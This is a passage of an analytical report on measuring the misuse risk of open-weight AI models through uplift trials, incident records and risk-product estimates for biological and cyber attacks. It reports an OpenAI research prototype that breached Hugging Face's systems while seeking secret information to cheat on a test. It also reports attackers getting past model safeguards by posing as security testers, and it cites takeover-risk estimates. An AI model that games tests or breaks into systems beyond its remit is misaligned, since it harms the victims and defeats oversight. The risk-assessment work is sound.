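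Developers can also keep too much secret. One practitioner complained that their published summaries often leave out how long participants had and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that requires these details. A finding from the four-group trial might read: "Among biology graduates, access to the new open model instead of the best older one raised completion of the test tasks by 3 percentage points over eight weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 8." This wording makes it clear that the finding does not apply to novices or to closed models.

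### Trials of cyberattacks

Researchers have already run hacking trials, including one with an open-weight model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Meta tested Llama 3 405B with 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each person spent an hour attacking a system with only a search engine, then an hour with the model as well. Because everyone had the model second, the trial cannot separate the model's effect from the benefit of an extra hour. It also compared the model only with internet search, as most of the biology trials did.

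*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three simulated attacks. Half could use AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in a trial this small. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed without AI, detecting an 18-point gain takes about 96 novices per group. This trial had fewer than 80 people per group across all skill levels.

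The models helped novices most at the start of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If so, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks as well as the share who succeed. A trial that recruits everyone in advance can't measure the increase in attempts.

Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up at least three times. Safeguards on closed models therefore slowed people down in a realistic test. But no group in the trial used an altered open model, so we can't tell how much faster those people would have been without refusals.

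Adding the two open-model groups would be much easier in a cyberattack trial than in a biology trial. Participants need computers instead of a laboratory, and they can attack a copy of a network without endangering anyone. The organisers could give everyone the same computing budget, so that people with a cheap open model could make more attempts. They could record how many steps each person completed before defenders shut them out, and how long it took. It would also help to have some participants in the open-model groups find an altered model and get it running themselves, while others received one ready to use. The difference in their results would indicate how much protection comes from the difficulty of running a large model.

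Competitions have more participants but provide weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. The teams with AI completed significantly more challenges, but they had chosen to use AI, so they may have been more skilled to begin with.

### Results that go out of date

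The findings of the AISI and RAND trial were out of date before they appeared in May 2026. In April, researchers at RAND had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it needed no knowledge of hacking and only had to restart processes that got stuck. In the original trial, people had eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges.

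The agents were newer models, but they also did the work themselves, whereas a chatbot gives advice that a person must understand and carry out. For tasks like these, a test of the agent alone may predict a novice's success fairly well, and an expensive trial with people adds less. Human trials remain more informative in biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work. The RAND researchers also concluded that cyber tests now need active defenders, because undefended systems have become too easy to attack.

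Nobody can run a large trial for every release. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. METR therefore suggests using a few large trials to check cheaper tests that researchers can repeat for each new model. Cheaper tests can't simply replace trials, because models now outperform experts on most of the biology tests that companies once used to rule out danger.

For open weights, this could work in three stages. First, the organisers of a large trial would give each model in the trial a set of cheap tests, such as written planning exercises, and record how the scores relate to participants' success. When a developer later proposes to release an open model, testers would remove its refusals, run the same tests and use the scores to estimate how much the model would help people. The next large trial would check those estimates and update the relationship between scores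 and success if it had changed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models score 40 and 60 on the cheap tests, and that 10 and 14 per cent of novices succeed with them. If the relationship is a straight line, about 16 per cent would succeed with a new open model that scores 70. But two points are too few to show whether the line is straight, and a score of 70 is outside the tested range. The estimate should therefore have a wide margin of error, and a score far above any earlier one would be a reason to run a new trial before publishing the weights.

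Forecasts collected before a trial's results are known can help people interpret those results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the Active Site results and each other's forecasts. Such agreement narrows the dispute about what a result means, though the estimates may still be wrong.

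Trials from different years are hard to compare because people get better at using AI. Open weights partly solve this problem. Every trial could give one group the same old open model, which will never change and which no company can withdraw. If later participants succeed more often with that model on the same tasks, the improvement must come from the people or their other tools. Any further gain with a newer model would then be easier to attribute to that model.

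## Can real-world incidents show the added risk?

Trials use volunteers and harmless tasks, so they can't show how often real attackers use open-weight models or how much damage they do with them. Records of actual attacks could show this, but they are hard to interpret. By late 2026 investigators had described several cyber operations that used open-weight models, but it isn't clear that the attacker in any of them needed a model with public weights.

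### Who can see misuse

The most detailed public account of worrying biological work with AI concerns a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no earlier public evidence of this kind from any AI developer.

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the filters confined this work to the weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted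 a complete grant application for a third user on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other cases involved toxins with possible medical uses. The filters let most of that work through because their purpose is to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

These cases are weak evidence of danger. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and said the cases did not show that biological threats were imminent. The users were working researchers, some with access to specialised laboratories, so Claude may have done little more than speed up their work.

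The cases are more useful for showing what a closed developer can see. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no record of it. After Anthropic banned the first platform's accounts, the operator regained access within days and changed the software to send users' sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic learned of this change because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code. Anthropic did not say whether the other models were open-weight or what answers they gave.

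Reports of misuse therefore depend on two things:

*reported cases = actual cases × chance of discovery*

Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 run open models privately. If the closed models' developers detect 30 per cent of the first group and outside investigators find 2 per cent of the second, the public record will contain 30 closed-model cases and two open-model cases, although the two kinds of misuse are equally common.

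Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. No developer could produce a similar count for people who run its open weights privately. But many people use open-weight models through hosted services, and the companies that run them can keep records and close accounts.

Reports from companies that sell closed models have their own bias. They cover only the misuse a company detects and chooses to disclose, and the company benefits from showing that its oversight works.

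### Attacks that used open-weight models

Investigators have described four sets of attacks in some detail.

| Operation | Open-weight model | How attackers reached it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's hosted service | Wrote commands to collect documents |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, China, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's hosted service | Chose targets and tried to break in |
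| Break-ins to over 600 firewalls, 2026 | DeepSeek, alongside Claude | Commercial services | Helped plan attacks |
| Chinese state-linked groups | DeepSeek and others | Not reported | Gathered information and wrote attack code |

The LAMEHUG malware arrived in emails aimed at Ukrainian government authorities, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributed it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. But the model only wrote short commands that programmers normally include in the malware. An ordinary script would have worked as well. So would almost any closed model, because the requests resembled routine computer administration. Generating new commands each time might help malware avoid detection, but it also made LAMEHUG dependent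 on a service that could cut it off.

The Zhuhai case is better documented because the hacker's AI agent accidentally exposed its owner's files on the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that DeepSeek had searched for weak systems, abandoned one product as unpromising and moved on to another, apparently without further instructions. DeepSeek sampled about 100 of the 25,209 systems that ran the second product in China and found three with vulnerable versions, but could not break into any of them. The hacker had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

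Unit 42 estimated that the model had done hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. A closed model could probably have done this too if it had complied, but OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Weak safeguards therefore seem to have mattered to this hacker. The public release of the weights did not matter, because the hacker used DeepSeek's own service, which the company could have offered while keeping the weights private.

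Incident databases can obscure whether AI caused the harm. Unit 42 attributed a theft of data to manual attacks, but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) attributes it to the AI-driven ones. An analyst who relied on the database would count a failed use of AI as a successful one.

In the firewall campaign, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills broke into devices in more than 55 countries within six weeks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, reports that the attacker got in through weak passwords and gave up on well-defended targets. Although the scanning and hacking tools were mostly free and widely available, AWS judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. AWS did not name the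 AI services used, but CyberInsider identified DeepSeek and Claude among them. Both helped plan attacks, so the campaign might have gone much the same way with Claude alone.

The evidence on Chinese state-linked groups comes mainly from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group wrote attack code with DeepSeek, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses, which ordinary scanning tools could have done. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A fourth posed as an engineer doing security tests to get Claude Code to move through another company's network. Closed models can therefore do this kind of work too, but TeamT5's chief analyst said that getting past Western safeguards takes much more effort.

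TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Attackers do not necessarily choose the most capable open model, so a rise in the best test scores may have little immediate effect on crime.

Some of the most advanced operations on record used closed models. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Counting incidents can't show whether skilled attackers prefer closed models or whether their use of open ones is harder to discover.

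### PromptLock

The clearest published example of malware built around a privately run open-weight model turned out to be a university experiment. Within weeks of the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that locks victims' files so that attackers can demand payment. This one, which ESET named PromptLock, used the smaller gpt-oss model, running locally, to write programs that searched for, copied and encrypted files.

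Researchers at New York University built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. They uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The prototype did not work outside the laboratory. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that two days after ESET announced PromptLock, the company learned it was academic work.

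Accounts differ on how wrong ESET was. iTnews wrote that the company took PromptLock for working ransomware made by criminals. But ESET's article, which presented PromptLock as a "first", also said that nobody had seen it in an attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished.

The OECD's monitor also has an entry for PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry correctly notes that PromptLock caused no harm, but anyone who counts entries as attacks would still get the wrong total. Investigators could tell from the files which model PromptLock used, but not who had made the program or why.

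### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

None of these operations was a catastrophe. Because catastrophes are rare, a few years without one is very weak evidence that open weights are safe.

Suppose that catastrophic attacks happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The chance of seeing none over a given period is:

*chance of no attacks = e^(−yearly rate × years)*

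To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet period, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for the rate:

*95% upper bound on the yearly rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ years ≈ 3 ÷ years*

| Time without an attack | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 3 years | 1 a year |
| 10 years | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 300 years | 1 a century |

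After three years with no attacks, the upper bound on the average rate is still about one a year, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. The true rate could be close to zero. The absence of attacks does count against extreme predictions. If the average were three a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 1 in 8,000.

The added risk is even harder to detect. Suppose the rate is one attack per century without open-weight models and two with them. The chance of three years without an attack is about 97 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. Even though open-weight models doubled the risk in this example, the record would probably look the same.

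The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although models are improving quickly. Years in which people had only weak open models provide little evidence about stronger ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only about a month by early December 2026, so the first row of the table applies to it. The record would also omit any attack that nobody traced to AI.

Ordinary cybercrime is easier to study because it happens every day. Researchers can look for a change in the number of attacks instead of waiting for the first catastrophe.

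### Comparing attacks before and after a release

In a rare before-and-after comparison, the research firm TeamT5 told reporters that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for developing malware. This increase does not measure the effect of open weights. The groups may have chosen to adopt AI because they were already expanding, and some attackers also used closed models. TeamT5 might also have detected more attacks because it was better equipped.

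A stronger study would compare attacks that a new open model makes easier with similar attacks that it does not affect:

*added attacks = attacks after − (attacks before × growth in the comparison group)*

Suppose attacks of the first kind rise from 200 to 260 a month after a release, while attacks of the second kind, the comparison group, rise from 100 to 120. The comparison group grew by 20 per cent, so the first kind would probably have reached 240 without the release. The estimated effect is 20 extra attacks a month. With counts this small, the margin of error would be about 80 in either direction, so researchers would need far more data to detect an effect of this size.

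Researchers would also have to choose the comparison group before seeing the results, and fill it with attacks that the model does not affect. Such attacks are difficult to find for a general-purpose model. If criminals switch from these attacks to ones the model helps with, the comparison group shrinks and the estimate of added risk is too high.

Frequent releases also make it harder to link a change in incidents to a particular model. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in consecutive months in 2026, while closed models were also improving. Attackers may also take months to adopt a new model, by which time several others are available.

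Some developers offer a model as a service before they publish its weights. Comparing attacks before and after the weights are published could separate the effect of public weights from the effect of the model itself, which almost no other evidence does. Moonshot planned a gap of at most 11 days for Kimi K3, which is far too short for this comparison. A gap of several months would be more informative, especially if investigators could identify the model behind each attack.

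### Identifying the model behind an attack

Victims usually can't identify the model behind an attack themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they left a log of more than 17,000 events, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model had driven the attack. It suggests either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traced the attack mainly to an unreleased OpenAI research prototype. According to OpenAI, the model had been looking for secret information that would let it cheat on a test. If OpenAI had not identified its own agents, an analyst might have recorded the breach as a possible case of open-weight misuse.

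Investigators can sometimes recognise AI-written code by its style. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped create the program, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but it named no other model. Style may also become less useful for identifying the attackers. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) warns that AI-assisted malware could make it much harder to recognise which attacks come from the same group.

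Most of the firm identifications came from attackers' mistakes. The Zhuhai hacker and the firewall attacker both left their files exposed. Investigators can therefore study careless attackers in detail but learn very little about careful ones.

Investigators could at least report their findings in a standard form. For each attack, they would record the model and version, whether the attacker ran it privately or through a service, whether anyone had altered it, and which steps of the attack the model completed. They would also record their confidence in each answer and any sign that the attacker had first tried a closed model and been refused, which is the detail most relevant to added risk. "Unknown" should be a separate category, because leaving out those cases would exaggerate the share of whichever models are easiest to identify.

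Such reports would have to protect victims and avoid revealing to other criminals which setup works best. Companies that host open models could add information from their own records, but that would give attackers who want to avoid notice a stronger reason to run models privately.

### What criminals advertise

Criminal forums show what people are doing who have not yet attacked anyone or have not been caught. Google monitors English- and Russian-language forums, and found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool for sale there was advertised as helping with phishing. Repeated surveys could track whether sellers switch to a new open model after its release, and whether prices fall as buyers learn to run one themselves.

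Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an analyst who said criminals could use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions of tools they previously had to buy. Another expert cautioned that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was not very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted.

Advertisements are also unreliable. Sellers advertised a toolkit called Xanthorox as a private, self-hosted AI, but it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. A survey that relied on the advertisement would have counted misuse of closed models as misuse of an open one. Google found that other criminal services made similar false claims.

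Researchers can reduce such errors by examining the tools themselves, as Google did. They will still miss state hackers and skilled groups that have no reason to advertise. Popularity doesn't measure harm either, since many of the people who download models that don't refuse requests may be researchers or just curious.

### Counting defensive use

A fair estimate of the effect of open weights also has to include the attacks they help to stop or contain:

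*net added harm = harm from added attacks − harm that added defences prevent*

The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders. The company's monitoring, which already used AI, detected the intrusion. Closed models' safeguards blocked staff from analyzing the attackers' log, so they ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, which Hugging Face said would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, no stolen passwords or keys had to leave the company. OpenAI confirmed that this work was under way before its security team contacted Hugging Face.

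The same test of marginal effect applies here. Hugging Face could have analysed the log by hand without an open-weight model, so GLM-5.2 seems to have saved it several days in an emergency. An older open model might have done the same. The company did not identify any specific damage that the faster analysis prevented. It has an interest in the reputation of open models, but it said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

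Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. His objection is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few security staff. Hugging Face had the engineers and hardware to run a large model at short notice, but most victims lack them.

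A model's developer can't see private defensive use any more than private misuse, and companies rarely publicise the attacks they stop. But security teams, unlike criminals, could openly answer a survey about which open model they used, whether a closed model had refused, how much time the open model saved them and what they would have done without it.

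## How do test results become an estimate of harm?

Incident records are too sparse to show how much harm open-weight models add, so analysts estimate it. They multiply a test result, such as how often novices succeed with a model, by the number of people who would attempt an attack and by the damage each success would do. The last two numbers are usually far less certain than the test result.

### The risk product

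The simplest version has three factors:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Expected harm is an average over many possible years. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates this product twice for each type of attack, with AI and without it, and subtracts one from the other. AI can change any of the three factors. To isolate the effect of open weights, an analyst would subtract a world that still contains closed models and older open ones. If the release changes only the chance of success, the result is:

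*added harm = attempts per year × share using the open model × rise in the chance of success × harm per success*

The chance of success is also a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage:

*chance of success = chance of getting the materials × chance of building the weapon × chance of releasing it effectively*

Defences can reduce any of these factors. For example, controls on materials make an attempt less likely to succeed, and vaccines reduce the harm if it does.

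Suppose a trial finds that 14 per cent of novices succeed at the laboratory stage with a new open model, compared with 10 per cent using the best tools they already had. The ratio of 1.4 is close to Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42, though Active Site's trial compared models with the internet. Suppose also that half of attackers would use the new model, half of those who built a weapon would release it effectively, and each successful attack would kill 10,000 people.

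| Attempts | Chance of getting the materials | Added attacks | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a year | 80% | 1 every 12.5 years | 800 |
| 10 a year | 2% | 1 every 500 years | 20 |
| 1 a decade | 80% | 1 every 1,250 years | 8 |
| 1 a decade | 2% | 1 every 50,000 years | 0.2 |

The top row is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 800. Every row uses the trial's only measurement, that the model makes its users 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 4,000.

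Help with laboratory work matters a good deal when 80 per cent of attackers can get the materials, because laboratory work is then the bottleneck, but it is useless to nearly everyone when only 2 per cent can. If, with ten attempts a year, the model also raised the chance of getting the materials from 2 to 4 per cent, that help alone would add 50 deaths a year, compared with 20 from the laboratory help alone. Both together would add 90, because the gains multiply.

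### The stages of a biological attack

In a RAND interview, Steph Guerra said that a biological attacker has to obtain materials; design, build and test the agent; turn it into a weapon; and release it. She said there were technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process, and that AI might weaken any of them.

Nobody can test the whole path, because a complete test would mean making and releasing a dangerous agent. Researchers can test some stages separately and multiply the results, but this may understate the risk, since someone skilled enough to pass one stage is more likely than average to pass the next.

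Most tests concentrate on the laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the operational side of bioweapon development was less well understood. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, though it used a chemical weapon, illustrates why operations matter. The cult made the nerve agent sarin but released it so crudely that 14 people died when hundreds could have. If AI can help with planning and logistics, laboratory trials don't measure part of the danger. However, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that current evaluations also miss physical bottlenecks, which are the main reason some people doubt that language models could lead to an attack.

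A RAND (2026) report by Guerra and colleagues recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards on open models.
- One expands the screening of customers and orders for biological materials, such as synthetic DNA.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models and by sharing warning signs.
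- Three deter attackers through early warning, tracing of attacks and rapid response to outbreaks.

DNA screening works the same way whichever model the buyer used, so, unlike monitoring, it helps against open models that people run privately. In the top row of the invented example, screening that cut the chance of getting the materials from 80 to 16 per cent would reduce the added deaths from 800 to 160 a year.

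RAND expects screening to work better against a lone individual than against a state, which has other ways to get materials. It also warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

### Putting numbers on a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the whole product for one narrow threat, in which individuals or groups of up to five people build a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimates are based on past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and surveys.

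| Factor, before any help from advanced AI | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and technology graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to build a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

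Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives a chance of about 0.8 per cent of an attack each year. Righetti thought a release had a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.16 per cent. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every factor, gave 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. Biologists account for about three-quarters of this risk, despite being the smallest group.

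He then supposed that a trial found AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of graduates to build an influenza virus, and that AI could also help them write satisfactory attack plans. The number of people capable of an attack rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people were less likely than the biologists to attempt an attack.

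Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption, which no laboratory trial can test, that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. He therefore doubled the rate of attempts among graduates and other people. Without that change, his central figures give a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent.

He also found that ability and motivation reinforce each other. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million left them below 33,000. Raising both brought them above 100,000.

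The risk also depends on how quickly a model lets people succeed, because most people give up. Righetti estimated that of would-be attackers willing to spend a month on a virus, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In the forecasts he used, 85 per cent of the graduates' chance of success came from people who would persist for at least six months. A model that let novices finish in three months could therefore add far more risk than one that only helped the most patient attackers. Trials should record how long people take to succeed as well as how many do.

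Righetti estimated that deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. These figures appear to be medians, the middle results of his simulations, although he calls them expected deaths. The averages are higher because a few simulated pandemics are extremely deadly. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for products of uncertain factors, the averages are roughly 8,000 and 58,000, an increase of 50,000.

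These estimates apply to AI without new safeguards and do not distinguish open models from closed ones. How much of the increase would come from open weights depends on how well closed models' safeguards hold.

### What experts forecast

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants also estimated how thirteen possible advances in AI would change that chance.

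The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5 per cent. But later that year the institute surveyed a different panel of 77 people for its study of the Active Site trial, and their median was again 0.3 per cent, even though the survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. This suggests that the actual test result alarmed forecasters less than the earlier panel had expected. The middle half of the later panel's answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

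The follow-up also shows how much weight forecasters give to laboratory trials. Among those who answered again, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned that models had helped novices less than expected. The panel also considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. That fivefold uplift only about doubled the forecast risk, to 0.7 per cent, which makes sense if other obstacles would still stop most attackers.

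Virologists did not predict the trial's result better than superforecasters. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of novices with access to AI models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent. In the trial, 5.2 per cent did. Both groups of forecasters were small, so chance may explain the difference between them, but both medians were too high, which is a reason to treat experts' risk estimates cautiously.

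The 2025 study also asked experts about safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if governments required closed weights and jailbreak protection for the most advanced models, and required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

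That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, or about 21,000 if each kills 2.5 million, the figure Righetti used. It is unclear how much of the reduction would come from closing the weights, because the experts considered closed weights and jailbreak protection together. DNA screening might provide much of the benefit even if weights stayed open.

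### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the harm from open weights directly in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a forum post he wrote soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He thought that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but that their benefits were probably larger.

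Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he said killed about 30 million people. He thought such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. Greenblatt said that some pandemics could be much worse than COVID-19 and that one attack might inspire others. Either could account for the difference, but he did not calculate how much they would add.

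The total is still plausible. It is about eight times Righetti's median increase of 12,000 but only twice the rough average of 50,000, and Righetti left out larger groups of attackers. However, the two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack.

Greenblatt compared a world with such open models to one where there are none and closed models are well protected. His figure is therefore for the combined effect of all open models at that level, not the risk added by one more release.

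He valued the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. His fear that very powerful AI systems might escape human control changed the balance in favour of open weights, because he thought they would reduce this danger by letting more people do safety research and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

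With those figures, open weights would save as many lives as are lost if they reduced the larger danger by only one part in 3,200. Five years at 100,000 deaths a year is 500,000 deaths, and 20 per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. For somebody who expected AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, the reduction would have to be about one part in 16.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Greenblatt accepted that open weights could help outsiders make AI more powerful, which might increase the danger. If open weights increased the danger by one part in 3,200, they would double the deaths instead of offsetting them. Nobody has measured an effect nearly that small, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open weights help safety research more than they speed up AI development.

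Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases, because they would probably cause many deaths and their benefits were uncertain. He also said open weights would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, for instance by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. His conclusion was about the models expected in 2025 and may not apply to much stronger ones. Even for the 2025 models, he wanted developers to filter out dangerous virology data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk.

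### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to start from real data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each estimates yearly financial losses:

*expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

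They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Small gains at each step produce a larger gain over the whole attack. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of success at each of five steps completes the attack 33 per cent of the time. If AI raises every chance to 90 per cent, he completes it 59 per cent of the time.

The team first estimated losses without useful AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight risk models, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

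AI available in 2025 increased the estimated losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing. No single factor consistently explained the increases. Estimated losses fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder such attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, so part of the fall was probably an artefact.

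The results for the ransomware model that both groups assessed are a reason to distrust the simulated answers. The simulated answers were close to the human experts' answers on probabilities, but up to 70 per cent lower on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total losses were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

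These risk models also do not isolate the effect of open weights. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's abilities, through either an altered open model or a jailbroken closed one. To estimate that effect, an analyst could run the risk models twice, once with only the tools already available, including closed models with their safeguards on, and once with the new open model added.

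The nine models leave out any response by defenders, so they may overstate losses where defenders use AI well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a way to include that response using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities by their probabilities. In its phishing example, the growth in attacks depends on which AI tools criminals can get and how well existing systems detect phishing. The network is then used to calculate the probability that the threat crosses a chosen limit.

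### Which inputs matter most

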